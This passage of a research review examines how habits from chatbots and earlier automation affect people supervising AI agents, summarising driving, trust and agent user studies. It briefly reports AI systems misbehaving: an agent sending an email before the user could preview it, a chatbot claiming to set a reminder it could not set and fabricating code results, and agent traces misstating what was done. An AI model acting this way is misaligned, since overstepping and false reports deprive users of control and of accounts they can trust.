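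The Boeing 737 MAX is better evidence about concealment than about habit, because people cannot replace an old response if nobody tells them it has stopped working. Like Boeing, developers of agents have a commercial reason to make a new product resemble the old one, since users don't need a training course for a familiar chat box.

### Updates to a car the driver already owns

Carmakers can now change how a car brakes or steers by sending it new software, known as an over-the-air update. A driver may find that the car handles slightly differently from the day before, much as a ChatGPT user may open the app and find that it now includes an agent.

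Kim's (2024) doctoral dissertation at the University of Iowa, *Driver’s mental model assessment on ADAS after over-the-air updates*, examined what drivers understand about advanced driver assistance systems (ADAS) after over-the-air software updates. One such system is adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set speed and a distance from the car ahead. One study looked at transfer from a familiar assistance system to a new one. Drivers' understanding of the new system was associated with the features it shared with the old one. They had more difficulty where information about the two systems was inconsistent.

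Osgood's account predicts this pattern, with help and interference appearing in the same people. But Kim measured only what drivers understood, and a driver who answers a question correctly may still do the wrong thing in traffic. The finding is also an association, so other differences between the features could account for part of it.

Another of Kim's studies tested whether drivers understand an updated system better after trying it. Those who had tried the collision warning system were more confident that they understood it but did not understand it better, while those who had tried the system that helped to control the car did understand it better but were not necessarily more confident. This study appears to be the same work as a simulator experiment in which 96 drivers received either pedestrian detection or traffic jam assistance as an over-the-air update, so the two should not count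 as separate evidence.

A likely reason is that drivers see more of what traffic jam assistance does. It keeps speeding up, slowing down and stopping the car for minutes at a time, so they can learn from watching it. A pedestrian warning acts only for a moment. When it is silent, the driver can't tell whether it has correctly found nothing or cannot detect what the driver thinks it can. Much of an agent's unattended work is just as hard to observe. After a month of silent nightly checks, an owner could feel familiar with the agent without having learned anything about it.

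### From cruise control to a car that drives itself

Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson (2025), in *Mind Over Matter*, came closest to tracing individual errors to an earlier machine. They recruited 16 drivers in the Gothenburg area who all owned cars with adaptive cruise control, which engineers call Level 1 automation. The test car offered two higher levels. At Level 2, it steered and kept its speed, but the driver had to supervise constantly. At Level 3, it drove itself on certain roads in light traffic, and the driver could stop watching until the car signaled them to take over.

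The Level 2 system was Volvo's real Pilot Assist. For Level 3, a person hidden in the back of the car drove, and a second hidden operator controlled the messages on the screen. Each participant drove for about 45 minutes on a public highway, thinking aloud, and gave an interview afterwards. The researchers had explained both systems beforehand, including the conditions under which Level 3 would be available.

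The researchers counted 64 errors and used the video, spoken comments and interview to assign each one to the misconception that seemed to matter most.

| Main source of the error | Wrong actions | Mode confusion | Omissions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion about what the system was for | 2 | 24 | 2 | 28 |
| Experience with earlier systems | 12 | 1 | 0 | 13 |
| Expectations from media and other people | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
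| Trust that the car could handle the situation | 11 | 0 | 0 | 11 |
| All errors | 37 | 25 | 2 | 64 |
| Drivers who made them | 5 | 8 | 2 | |

Only the 13 errors in the second row look like carry-over. Adaptive cruise control works whenever the driver switches it on. Novakazi and colleagues suggest that some drivers expected the same of Level 3 and kept trying to start it where it was unavailable. One driver described the Level 2 system as working "like any other car". Another assumed they could intervene in Level 3 at any time, as they could in their own car.

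The 12 wrong actions that the researchers traced to experience made up a fifth of the errors. Five drivers made all 37 wrong actions, so these 12 came from five drivers at most. Every participant owned a car with cruise control, yet most did not make this mistake. Nearly as many errors came from things the drivers had read or heard. One driver wanted to use Level 3 in the city because they had read that it worked well there.

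The largest source, confusion about what the two systems were for, is harder to classify. Some drivers let go of the wheel at Level 2, where they needed to keep hold of it. Others supervised too much at Level 3, holding the wheel and watching the road when they could have relaxed. A habit from ordinary cars would produce this extra supervision, but the drivers had other reasons for it. One said, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time," and several pointed to the law. Watching over an unfamiliar car on a public highway is also prudent. Chatbot users may carry over caution in the same way, such as by reading every line an agent produces when checking its list of actions would be enough.

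In both omissions, the drivers responded to the prompt to take over from Level 3 by moving their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons that would have returned control. They thought the car was warning them about their grip. At Level 2 it showed a warning if the driver let go, so they may have been applying what they had learned minutes earlier in the same car. The researchers attribute both cases to confusion about purpose. Another team could reasonably have called them transfer, so the totals depend heavily on judgment.

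Novakazi and colleagues also prepared two versions of the display. One had confused drivers in an earlier study, and the other gave clearer prompts about what the car could do and what the driver was responsible for. Every participant used both, making 31 errors with the older display and 33 with the redesigned one. That difference is too small to be meaningful with so few drivers, but a display that removed the main cause of the errors should have led to far fewer. The researchers conclude that what drivers already believed mattered more than the design of the screen.

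This conclusion goes a little too far. The redesign may not have been good enough, and two displays cannot represent all the ways of showing a driver who is in charge. The study also included no drivers who had never used cruise control, the one group that could have settled the question of carry-over. If such drivers had made as many errors of the same kind, the 13 cases would have needed another explanation. The participants also had less than an hour with the car. Longer use might have corrected their errors, although Novakazi and colleagues cite earlier research in which owners drove new cars with Level 1 and Level 2 systems for seven months, and time alone did not guarantee that they understood the systems.

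### How far the comparison with agents reaches

The pilots had completed a training course or were about to, and the drivers in the Gothenburg study had heard an explanation of both systems before setting off. Most people who start using an agent have had neither training nor an explanation, which is reason enough to expect them to do worse. Pilots also work in pairs, follow checklists and are tested in a simulator, while students can give an agent access to their email without being tested at all.

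Other differences favour the agent user. A pilot abandoning a takeoff has only seconds to act, and so may a driver who must take over from an automated car. Someone supervising an agent can often wait, ask it what it has done and undo the damage. For example, they can usually correct an embarrassing mistake such as a wrong date in an email.

The numbers from these studies are of limited use for agents because the machines differ. Novakazi and colleagues could count errors because the Level 3 system had a single set of conditions for use, and any attempt to start it outside them was plainly wrong. Sarter and Woods could check a pilot's answer against the manual. Researchers could check users' expectations about an agent's permission settings in the same way. But no one can say what a user should have expected an agent to do with a vague request, so no one can calculate how often users get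 it wrong.

The briefing is probably the most useful point of comparison. The Gothenburg drivers had only two functions to learn, and half of them confused the two even though the researchers had just explained both.

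## Laboratory experiments on AI updates and trust carried between systems

Unlike the Gothenburg drivers, participants in a laboratory experiment can all start with the same unfamiliar AI. Researchers let them learn how it behaves, then change it for only some of them. But the participants' habits are only minutes old when the AI changes, and in most of these experiments the AI only gives advice or answers questions, so its mistakes cost a participant a few cents at most.

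### How a better AI can make a team worse

An updated AI can be more accurate overall and still fail in cases where its users have learned to rely on it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, proposed a way to measure this. The compatibility of an update is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

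C(h₁, h₂) = Σ A(x, h₁(x)) · A(x, h₂(x)) / Σ A(x, h₁(x))

Here h₁ is the old version, h₂ is the new one and x is a case. A is 1 if a version's recommendation for the case is right and 0 if it is wrong. The top of the fraction counts the cases both versions got right, and the bottom counts the cases the old version got right. A score of 1 means the update introduced no new errors.

Suppose an old AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, and its user has learned which ones. The user accepts its recommendations in those 80 cases and does the other 20 by hand, getting 18 right. The new AI is right in 90 cases but wrong in 10 of the 80 that the old AI got right, so the update's compatibility is 70/80, or 0.875.

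| | Old AI | New AI, user unchanged | New AI, user has relearned |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 80 | 90 | 90 |
| Right among the cases the user accepts | 80 of 80 | 70 of 80 | 90 of 90 |
| Right among the cases done by hand | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 9 of 10 |
| Team score | 98 | 88 | 99 |

A user who carries on as before loses ten points and does worse than the AI would alone. Relearning would gain the user only one point over the old score. New errors do no harm in cases the user would have handled by hand, so Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility with a particular user's mental model, which counts only the cases where that user trusts the AI.

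The researchers tested the idea with a game for paid online workers. In each round, an AI named Marvin judged whether an object was defective. A worker who accepted Marvin's answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. The researchers assigned the right answers at random, so workers could not learn to judge the objects themselves. They could learn only where Marvin failed, for example on blue squares.

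The AI, Marvin, was right 80% of the time for the first 75 rounds and 85% of the time for the next 75. For one group of workers, its errors stayed on the same kind of object after the update. A second group got a compatible update, which limited the errors to part of the old set, such as small blue squares. A third got an incompatible update, after which Marvin began to fail on objects it had previously judged correctly. The compatible update raised workers' earnings. The incompatible one left workers worse off than if Marvin had never improved, because they had to learn its weak points again.

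The workshop paper shows this result as a graph and does not state the number of workers, so it is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. The payments made the result likely. By simple arithmetic, a worker who knew exactly where Marvin failed would have averaged 3.2 cents a round before the update and 3.4 cents after it. Accepting a single new error cost 16 cents. The same update might have helped in a game with smaller penalties.

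Developers can easily produce incompatible updates by accident. Bansal and colleagues trained programs to predict reoffending, unpaid loans and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra examples improved every program, but the new versions were right in only 40% to 76% of the cases the old versions had got right, with the lowest figure for hospital deaths. Adding a penalty for new errors during training raised this share, at first with little loss of accuracy, so developers can spare users some of the relearning.

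### When the error is an action

The compatibility score compares two versions of an AI and leaves out what the user does between the AI's recommendation and the result. This omission is serious when someone moves from a chatbot to an agent. Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 emails and gets 80 right. The user reads them all and corrects 18 of the other 20, so 98 good emails go out. An agent that runs on the same language model writes the same 100 emails and sends them before the user can correct any. It succeeds wherever the chatbot succeeded, so its compatibility is a perfect 1, but only 80 good emails go out.

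A more useful measure for agents would be the share of tasks that ended well with the chatbot and still end well with the agent if the user supervises in the same way. In this example, it is 80 of 98, or about 82%. This would be harder to measure than Marvin's accuracy, because an email can be acceptable in many forms, and deleting the wrong folder is far worse than writing a clumsy sentence. Marvin's players also saw the result of every round immediately, which an agent's user often does not.

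Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, studied updates to an AI agent. Their 280 online participants watched a simple agent move around a grid, collecting coloured balls and trying to avoid lava on its way to a goal. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the software then selected a new version that matched the corrections as closely as possible. The researchers told participants that an update could make the agent worse.

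Before deciding whether to accept an update, one group watched the old and new versions side by side on the board where they had made their corrections. Another group watched both versions on a board where their scores differed most. When the update had made the agent worse across a set of 18 boards, the first group chose correctly 42.0% of the time and the second group 72.7%.

Solomon and colleagues attribute the acceptance of harmful updates partly to a tendency to assume that updates help. Another reason is that a new version could do better on the board the first group saw and worse on the rest, so some participants who accepted a harmful update had correctly judged what they saw. Expecting an improvement was also reasonable, since 65% of updates improved the agent's average score among participants who received every update automatically.

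The first group nevertheless rated their demonstration higher for showing how their feedback had changed the agent. Similarly, someone who tries a new agent on a familiar task may be pleased with the result but learn little about where the agent fails. The remedy is hard to copy because the researchers had to know how both versions would score on every board to find the most revealing one. No developer has those scores for everything people might ask an email agent to do.

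### Trust that carries over between tasks

Users also form a general impression of how good a system is and apply that impression to tasks they haven't seen it do. Trust carry-over occurs when trust or distrust formed on one system or task affects how much users rely on another.

In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction*, Soh, Xie and colleagues (2019; first results published in 2018) studied trust transfer with 32 people, a household robot and a simulated self-driving car. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted each machine to do certain tasks. They then watched each machine either succeed or fail at two tasks of one kind, and again rated their trust in it for the original tasks.

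Watching the machine do a task changed people's trust in it most for similar tasks, but also somewhat for different ones. With the household robot, people's trust in it to do a new task of the same kind differed by only 0.28 points from their trust in it to do the task they had just watched. The gap was 1.78 points for a different kind of task, such as crossing a room instead of picking up an object.

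After seeing a machine succeed, people also carried trust from harder tasks to easier ones more than from easier tasks to harder ones. With the car, the gap was 1.25 points when the task they judged was easier than the one they had watched and 2.43 points when it was harder. If this applies to AI agents, a chatbot that writes difficult emails well may lead its user to trust an agent to send them, since sending seems easier. But Soh and colleagues measured only the trust people reported, and each person saw just two demonstrations per machine.

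In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) gave 240 US adults three tasks in random order, all with the same simulated assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. In each of a task's ten rounds, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, saw the correct answer, and then estimated, from 0 to 100, the AI's chance of being right next time.

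Participants carried some of their expectations from one task into the next. When someone's estimate at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their first estimate in the next task was 3 to 4 points higher, depending on the statistical model. This can lead to too much trust or too little, because people will tend to expect too much of the AI when they move from the picture questions to the grammar task, and too little when they move the other way.

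Participants corrected these expectations slowly as they gained experience. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, provides a benchmark for how far each answer should move the estimate. If someone estimates the AI's accuracy at 50% and holds that view as firmly as if they had already seen ten answers, one more correct answer should raise the estimate by (100 − 50)/(10 + 1), or about 4.5 points. Participants moved in the right direction but only about half as far, which in this example would be about 2.4 points. Biswas and colleagues inferred how firmly participants held their views by asking how they would react to a right or a wrong answer, so participants also moved less than they had predicted.

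These estimates affected behaviour. Participants let the AI answer more often when they thought it was accurate, and less often when they were confident in their own ability. Handing over the whole answer is closer to using an agent than reading advice is, but the answer affected only participants' bonuses, and they found out at once whether it was right.

Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over between unrelated tasks as a departure from rational belief. This seems too strict, because the same assistant did all three tasks, and a person who knows little about how it works has some reason to think that a system that is unreliable at one task will be unreliable at another.

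Each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation also went with a first estimate 8.4 points higher. A 30-point difference in what people believed at the end of the previous task had about as large an effect. Participants who knew more about AI also started with somewhat higher estimates. An experienced chatbot user who trusts an agent too readily may therefore do so because of a trusting disposition that also led them to use chatbots.

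### Distrust carries over too

A few bad experiences can make people too cautious. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023), Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues asked participants to bet up to 10 cents on whether a simulated AI had answered a question correctly. The questions had made-up premises, so people had to judge each answer by the confidence the AI reported. For one group, this confidence was a good guide for all 60 questions. For another, the AI gave wrong answers with high confidence to questions 11 to 15, and its confidence was a good guide again for the last 45.

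The group that saw the five errors bet 5 cents on average, compared with 7 cents in the other group. Their judgments of whether the AI was right were also less accurate, at 78% compared with 89%. Their bets recovered very slowly, although the AI was performing as well as before the errors. Their caution cost them money. After the errors they earned 4.0 cents per question, compared with 5.2 cents in the other group.

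In a further experiment, the AI answered trivia and mathematics questions but made the confident errors in only one of the two subjects. Bets on that subject fell by 0.94 cents and bets on the other by 0.53 cents. The loss of trust was thus more than half as large on the subject in which the AI had not misled anyone. A person whose chatbot once invented references might likewise check every file that an agent copies, even if the agent copies files perfectly.

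Some of this caution was justified. By the fifteenth question, the AI's confidence had been badly misleading in a third of cases, and participants couldn't know that the problem was over. Sessions averaged less than seven minutes, so the experiment doesn't show whether such distrust would last until the next day.

Distrust can also spread from one AI to others. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) had 684 people read about an assistant called Ezal, described either as a human or as an AI. Ezal either deliberately installed malicious software at work to have an excuse for falling behind, or installed ordinary software by the standard procedure. People who read about the AI's misconduct rated AIs in general as more likely to act immorally (an average of 3.61 on a seven-point scale) than those who read the harmless version (2.51). The human's misconduct made no significant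 difference to ratings of humans in general (4.15 against 4.05).

The "double standard" in the title refers to how readily blame spreads. People still rated AIs as less likely than humans to act immorally, even after reading about the misconduct. The difference between the human and AI stories was modest, accounting for about 4% of the variation in ratings after excluding variation due to the other effects. A separate experiment with 720 people asked about chatbot assistants and human assistants instead of all AIs and all humans, and blame spread to both groups to a similar degree.

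Moral judgements are only indirect evidence about supervision, since a person can think badly of AIs and still let one manage their inbox. Two other sets of experiments are more relevant. Manoli and colleagues summarise 13 experiments with over 3,000 people, in which an AI's wrong decision about welfare payments damaged opinions of other AIs more than a human's wrong decision damaged opinions of other humans. Biswas and colleagues cite a study in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. Someone disappointed by a chatbot could therefore avoid a good agent or supervise it more closely than necessary.

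### Whether understanding the system helps

Explaining how a new system works is an obvious remedy for wrong beliefs that people bring to it. In *From Use to Oversight*, Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues (2026) tested how such an explanation affects oversight. Forty-eight people with little experience of AI writing tools each wrote a job application letter with an assistant that suggested how to continue the text. Half, chosen at random, first watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute video that also explained how it produced its suggestions. The researchers planted a spelling or grammar mistake in two of every five suggestions.

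The longer video improved people's understanding, as a short test confirmed, but it did not lead them to exercise more control. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they asked for suggestions, accepted them, edited them or gave the assistant instructions. The group that watched the longer video left more errors in their letters, by about two-thirds of a standard deviation (d = 0.67). In an exploratory analysis, they also accepted more of the flawed suggestions relative to the length of their letters, a moderate difference (r = 0.35).

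Rismani and colleagues suggest that understanding the assistant may have made people trust it too much. In support, the group with the fuller explanation found the assistant easier to use, although this difference was no longer significant after correcting for the number of ratings compared. The researchers also suggest that people may have been sensibly putting speed ahead of polish. The letters were equally good in relevance, flow and tone.

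There are strong reasons for caution about this result. A pilot with eight people found the opposite effect: 11% of the suggestions accepted by those with the fuller explanation contained errors, compared with 22% in the other group. Native English speakers made up 67% of the group that saw the short video and 42% of the group that saw the long one, which could have affected the result because the errors were in English. The researchers found no significant effect of native language on accepting flawed suggestions, but with 24 people in each group they could easily have missed one.

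Even if the effect is real, it concerns one kind of explanation. The long video taught people how the assistant generated and filtered its suggestions, which a person can understand without knowing how often the suggestions contain mistakes. People supervising an agent may benefit more from knowing which actions it takes without asking and where it tends to fail. The participants also had few old habits to overcome, because the researchers deliberately chose people who were new to these tools.

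## User studies of chatbot users who meet an agent

A few researchers have watched experienced chatbot users try a working agent or studied what chatbot users and agent users believe about their systems.

### Twenty students and an email

Pochampally and colleagues came closest to studying chatbot users who meet an agent. Their participants were 20 computer science students who had all used ChatGPT but had never used OpenClaw or a comparable agent. Twelve had tried some tool that acts on its user's behalf, mostly "a few times".

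The students did five tasks in the same order, in sessions of about 45 minutes. They had OpenClaw find a tuition deadline in a folder of mixed documents, email a professor, compare three internship offers, plan two busy days, and check which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5 on seven criteria. This report gives the average ratings for three of them.

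| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to be asked before the agent acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Email a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internships | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan two days | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students commented that OpenClaw had sent the email without asking, and 18 wrote that they had wanted a preview. Yet most thought the email was adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues use the term delegation regret for a user's regret over an action that the agent did competently but the user would not have authorised. One student admitted telling OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought the agent should have stopped for a review.

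The importance of the task does not explain the difference. The researchers considered the submission check the most consequential of the five tasks, but the wish for approval was weakest there. The agent only named a file in that task, and the student still decided what to hand in.

These results could mean that students wrongly expected the agent to show a draft first because they were used to chatbots, or that they knew it would not and were sensibly cautious. Students would give the same rating for wanting approval in either case.

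Most of the evidence suggests that the students were cautious. Before starting, 15 of the 20 students listed security and unintended actions as concerns. Afterwards, 14 rated OpenClaw more capable than a normal chatbot and 18 rated it more risky, so most saw the two as different. The students also rated how well they had understood what the agent would do before it acted. This rating was lower for the email than for the other tasks, but the differences between tasks were not statistically significant. However, the complaint from the student who had asked for the email to be sent suggests that at least some people expected the agent to pause.

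The six habits would mostly lead users to supervise too little, but these students asked for more supervision. They rated the agent as needing only slightly more supervision for the email (2.60) than for the other tasks (2.05 to 2.35). They wanted it to stop only once, before sending, and did not want to watch it work. Chatbot users already get that pause because they have to send the email themselves. The wish for a preview may therefore be a chatbot habit that serves people well with an agent.

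The ratings measure what the students wanted, not how they would supervise an agent for a month. Someone who asks for approval prompts may later approve them unread. The documents were mock-ups and the email went to a test account, which probably made the students react less strongly. The tasks also came in a fixed order, so the effect of the email is hard to separate from the effect of its coming second. But trust was back at 3.95 on the next task, so the students' distrust did not spread as it had in the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues. One possible reason is that OpenClaw had overstepped without getting anything wrong.

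### Chatbot users try Operator and Manus

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, studied 31 people who had never used an agent, most of them frequent users of chatbots and similar tools. Over a video call, each person thought aloud while trying two of three tasks: planning a three-day holiday, making slides for a ten-minute talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on personal or professional development. They used Operator, a browser-based OpenAI agent that the company has since replaced, or Manus, which could also handle files and run commands.

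Participants generally completed the tasks and liked the agents, but Shome and colleagues identified five barriers. The agents behaved in ways that did not fit users' mental models, presumed trust before they had earned it, suited only some collaboration styles, gave people too much to read, and judged their own progress badly.

Several of the difficulties seem to come from using the agent like a chatbot. Some people typed only the first step of the task, intending to give the next step after the reply, which is a good way to keep control with a chatbot. The agent treated the first step as the whole task and carried on, and the users felt trapped.

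Others did the opposite and wrote a long, detailed first prompt because they thought everything depended on it. Users hesitated when they feared that a prompt would set off far more work than they wanted, which Shome and colleagues call "prompt gambling." One person expected to supply the material for the slides, but the agent did the research itself.

People were also unsure how to step in. Manus accepted new messages while it worked, but some participants did not notice its invitation to send them or worried that typing would make it lose its progress. One wanted "a pause button if it's going off the rails", and another asked for a stop button. When Operator needed participants to sign in to Google Slides, it asked them to take over the browser. Some thought it was asking them to make the slides themselves, and one complained, "You're throwing the job back at me."

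Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent. Operator often froze without an error message, and many users did not realise that anything had gone wrong. Chatbot users are used to waiting for a reply, which could have led them to wait too long, but the lack of an error message explains their delay at least as well.

Shome and colleagues state that they had no chatbot baseline, so they do not claim that chatbots are free of these barriers. They argue that the consequences are greater with agents. A chatbot user can clarify a vague prompt with one more message, but an agent can begin a long series of actions before the user sees the misunderstanding.

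The study also had no participants without chatbot experience. People might go one step at a time with any unfamiliar assistant, including a human one. Participants with broadly similar experience also reacted in opposite ways, some giving a single step and others a page of detail. One shared habit cannot explain both reactions, though uncertainty about a new tool can.

### Chatbot users who expected an agent

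Some people treated their chatbot as an agent long before most people had one. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for such mistakes in public logs from a free chat website, dating from April 2023 to May 2024. The site ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models but handled only text. It could not open web pages, run programs or remember earlier conversations, so any request that relied on those abilities was mistaken.

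The researchers had language models screen 11,429 English-language conversations containing Python code, then read the ones the models flagged. After they removed duplicates and conversations in other languages, 754 remained, and 450 of those showed at least one of eight mistaken expectations.

| The user expected the chatbot to | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Read a web page or other online source | 221 |
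| Calculate like a calculator | 85 |
| Run code | 84 |
| Produce an image, sound or other non-text result | 62 |
| Remember an earlier conversation | 8 |
| Use the person's own computer | 7 |
| Know about the latest software versions | 6 |
| Clear the conversation on command | 5 |

Many of these people expected too much of the chatbot, the opposite of what the six habits describe. One asked it to copy code to the clipboard. Another asked for a reminder to call someone in two days, and the chatbot said it had set one. The eight users who expected it to remember an earlier conversation did not assume that each conversation starts afresh. An agent with memory files and access to a calendar could have met all of these requests.

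Such errors are easy to make because the abilities depend on the product rather than the language model. A company can connect the same model to web search or not, and the chat box looks the same either way. In 2023, OpenAI introduced a tool for running code as an option for paying customers, and later made it a default feature. A request could therefore work in one chat box and fail in another, then work in both some months later. Users who learned in 2023 that a chatbot cannot set reminders may have been right then but be wrong about the system they use now.

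Users could not reliably find out what the chatbot was unable to do by asking it. It plainly refused in only 31% of the 450 conversations, and in others it invented the result of a program it had not run or described a page it had not read. Refusals were most common for requests for images and other non-text results, at 63%. Those 62 conversations came from 62 different internet addresses, so the logs show no repeat attempts. For requests involving web pages, the refusal rate was 25%, and users at 26 of the 144 addresses made the mistake in more than one conversation.

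O'Brien and colleagues suggest that people correct a belief when they can see it fail. They also raise the possibility that people who saw a failure gave up on the site, while those who received a convincing fabrication came back.

A survey of 73 experienced agent users in *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has a similar ambiguity. Participants rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. Those who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did those who only thought it could happen. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But people can report only the failures they noticed, so anyone who missed a failure would not be counted as having experienced it.

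A request in the chat logs shows what a person assumed but not what they believed, and some people were probably testing the chatbot. The counts are minimums because the screening will have missed cases, and 450 out of 11,429 is not an estimate of how many users were confused. The logs also predate the web search, memory and agents that chat products now offer, so they are better evidence of how such errors arise than of which errors people make today.

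### Which memory is the agent using?

Users can know that an agent keeps notes and still struggle to supervise those notes. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 software developers who regularly used programming agents on several projects, and reviewed the agents' logs and memory with them. All 12 said they could not see which memory an agent was following while it worked. Eleven rarely looked at individual entries, and ten usually checked the memory only after a result had gone wrong. One developer opened the list of memories during the interview and found over a thousand lines.

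Seven developers had asked the agent to repeat what it remembered. This tests only what the agent reports, and such reports can be unreliable. Another developer described asking the agent why it had ignored a stored rule. The agent apologised, promised to fix the problem and made the same mistake again.

These developers knew that the agent carried information from one session to the next, so they did not share the chatbot user's false belief. Ten had copied context files into new projects with little revision, trusting the agent to interpret them properly. The developers had no way to see which notes the agent was using, and someone who had never used a chatbot would have had the same problem.

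Zhang and colleagues then built MemoSync, a program that lists the notes an agent is going to use, marks them in the reply as the agent applies them, and afterwards reports any the agent violated. They tested it with 132 people who had used AI programming tools. Everyone built parts of two rental websites with the same agent over four sessions. One group used MemoSync. In the second group, the agent had an automatic memory, and participants could read a summary of it. The third group shared a text file with the agent that they could read and edit.

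After each session, participants saw every stored note and rated how completely the agent remembered it. The MemoSync group averaged 94%, the automatic group 87% and the text-file group 76%, where 100% means assessing every note correctly. The text-file group could read and edit everything but scored lowest, apparently because its members lost track of the file as it grew.

Participants also rated how far the agent had applied each note. The researchers compared these ratings with those of an AI model that examined the finished code. The model's judgments matched the researchers' own on 97.5% of a sample of 200. On a five-point scale, the average difference between the participants' ratings and the model's was 0.19 with MemoSync, 0.42 with automatic memory and 0.38 with the text file. Participants erred in both directions, so they did not generally overestimate how well the agent followed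 its notes.

Both measures favor trusting users more than they appear to. Every note on the list was in the agent's memory, so a person who assumed that the agent remembered everything would have scored 100%. The agent also applied most notes well in all three groups, so a person who assumed that it applied every note well would have been nearly right. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people can catch the rare note that the agent ignores or misapplies.

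Over the study's four sessions, MemoSync users inspected the memory about 70 times on average, compared with seven to nine times in the other groups, yet they did not report a heavier workload. The other groups could have inspected it more often but seldom did so without a reminder. Nine developers used MemoSync for a week. One left the agent working while writing a paper and returned to a warning that the agent had ignored a stored rule. The developer said the mistake would have gone unnoticed with earlier tools.

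### Checking the work and still missing the error

Instead of judging an agent only by its reply, users can check what it did. Most agents provide a trace, a record of their steps and reasons that often includes screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how well people can use traces. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who already knew about agents. The agent was Magentic-UI, which browses the web and lets its user edit the plan and approve important actions.

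In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Four focused on the final result, and another four looked deeper only if something in it seemed wrong. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer, most often because the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it. This happened in six attempts, and only three of those six participants noticed.

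A trace is an account of the work, and it can be wrong. One participant read in the log that the agent had put three items in an online shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

The second study showed people tasks an agent had finished, with three kinds of summary. They recognised a wrong answer 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% of the time with a checklist of the answer's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each kind of summary came with different tasks, so this comparison is rough. People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the process had looked reasonable.

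In the third study, the researchers linked a checklist to the trace and compared this display with the plain trace. Twelve new participants used both, with about five minutes for each task. They judged 77% of the answers correctly with the checklist and 73% without it, which is not a meaningful difference in so small a study. The published averages imply that people accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The checklist helped them find errors faster, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, they were more confident in it with the checklist (4.8 on a seven-point scale) than without it (3.6).

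These participants knew their job was to check, had the whole record and had used agents before, yet they accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. Long traces and plausible steps are enough to produce that result without any habit from chatbots. People would probably check less in everyday use, as several participants predicted they would, and saving that effort may be reasonable for a low-stakes question.

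### The evidence for each habit

| Habit | Nearest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Judge the reply | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues: most people started from the answer, and many missed errors even with the trace | Whether chatbot users look at the actions less than other people do |
| 2. Nothing happens between messages | None | Whether people check on work that the agent starts by itself |
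| 3. Each conversation starts afresh | Zhang and colleagues: developers knew that memory persisted but could not see which notes were in use | Whether newcomers open a new chat to escape a mistake in a saved note |
| 4. Instructions stay in force | Zhang and colleagues: 11 of 12 developers could not tell whether a stored instruction had taken effect | Whether newcomers expect a typed instruction to last through a long run |
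| 5. Typing or closing the window stops it | Shome and colleagues: some people hesitated to type during a run or wanted a stop button | Whether people think that closing the window ends the work |
| 6. Same box, same system | O'Brien and colleagues: users assumed abilities that a similar-looking product might have had | Whether people notice when a familiar box switches from chatbot to agent |

Osgood's account predicts the most interference for the second habit, but there is no evidence about it from user studies. In every study described here, a person started each task. The hour-long sessions in a laboratory or on a video call were also too short for an agent to work overnight. The week-long trial of MemoSync was long enough, but it tracked work that the developers had requested.

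### The missing comparison

None of these studies compared people with different histories on the same agent. Such a comparison would need at least three groups: people who have used chatbots but not agents, people who have used agents, and people who have used neither. Everyone would use the same agent for several days, with the same settings and tasks. The agent would do some work at night, save an incorrect note, and keep running after the user closed its window.

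If chatbot habits mislead people, chatbot users should do worse on these points than people with no AI experience. If agents are just hard for newcomers, both groups should make the same mistakes, and experienced agent users should make fewer. If the display is the problem, experienced agent users should struggle too.

The groups would also differ in ways unrelated to habit, such as technical skill. But people with less technical skill should do worse at nearly everything, so if the chatbot group did worse only on these points, it would be hard to explain by anything other than habit, particularly if the randomised experiment with an invented assistant gave the same result.

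The groups would have to be much larger than 20 or 31 people. If half of the chatbot users and 30% of the people without AI experience missed something the agent had done overnight, a study would need about 93 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Researchers should also ask participants beforehand whether they expect the agent to show them drafts, keep notes or work at night, since the answers would help separate false beliefs from automatic responses. The questions could prompt people to check what the agent has done, so only half of each group should receive them.

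## What records of deployed agents show

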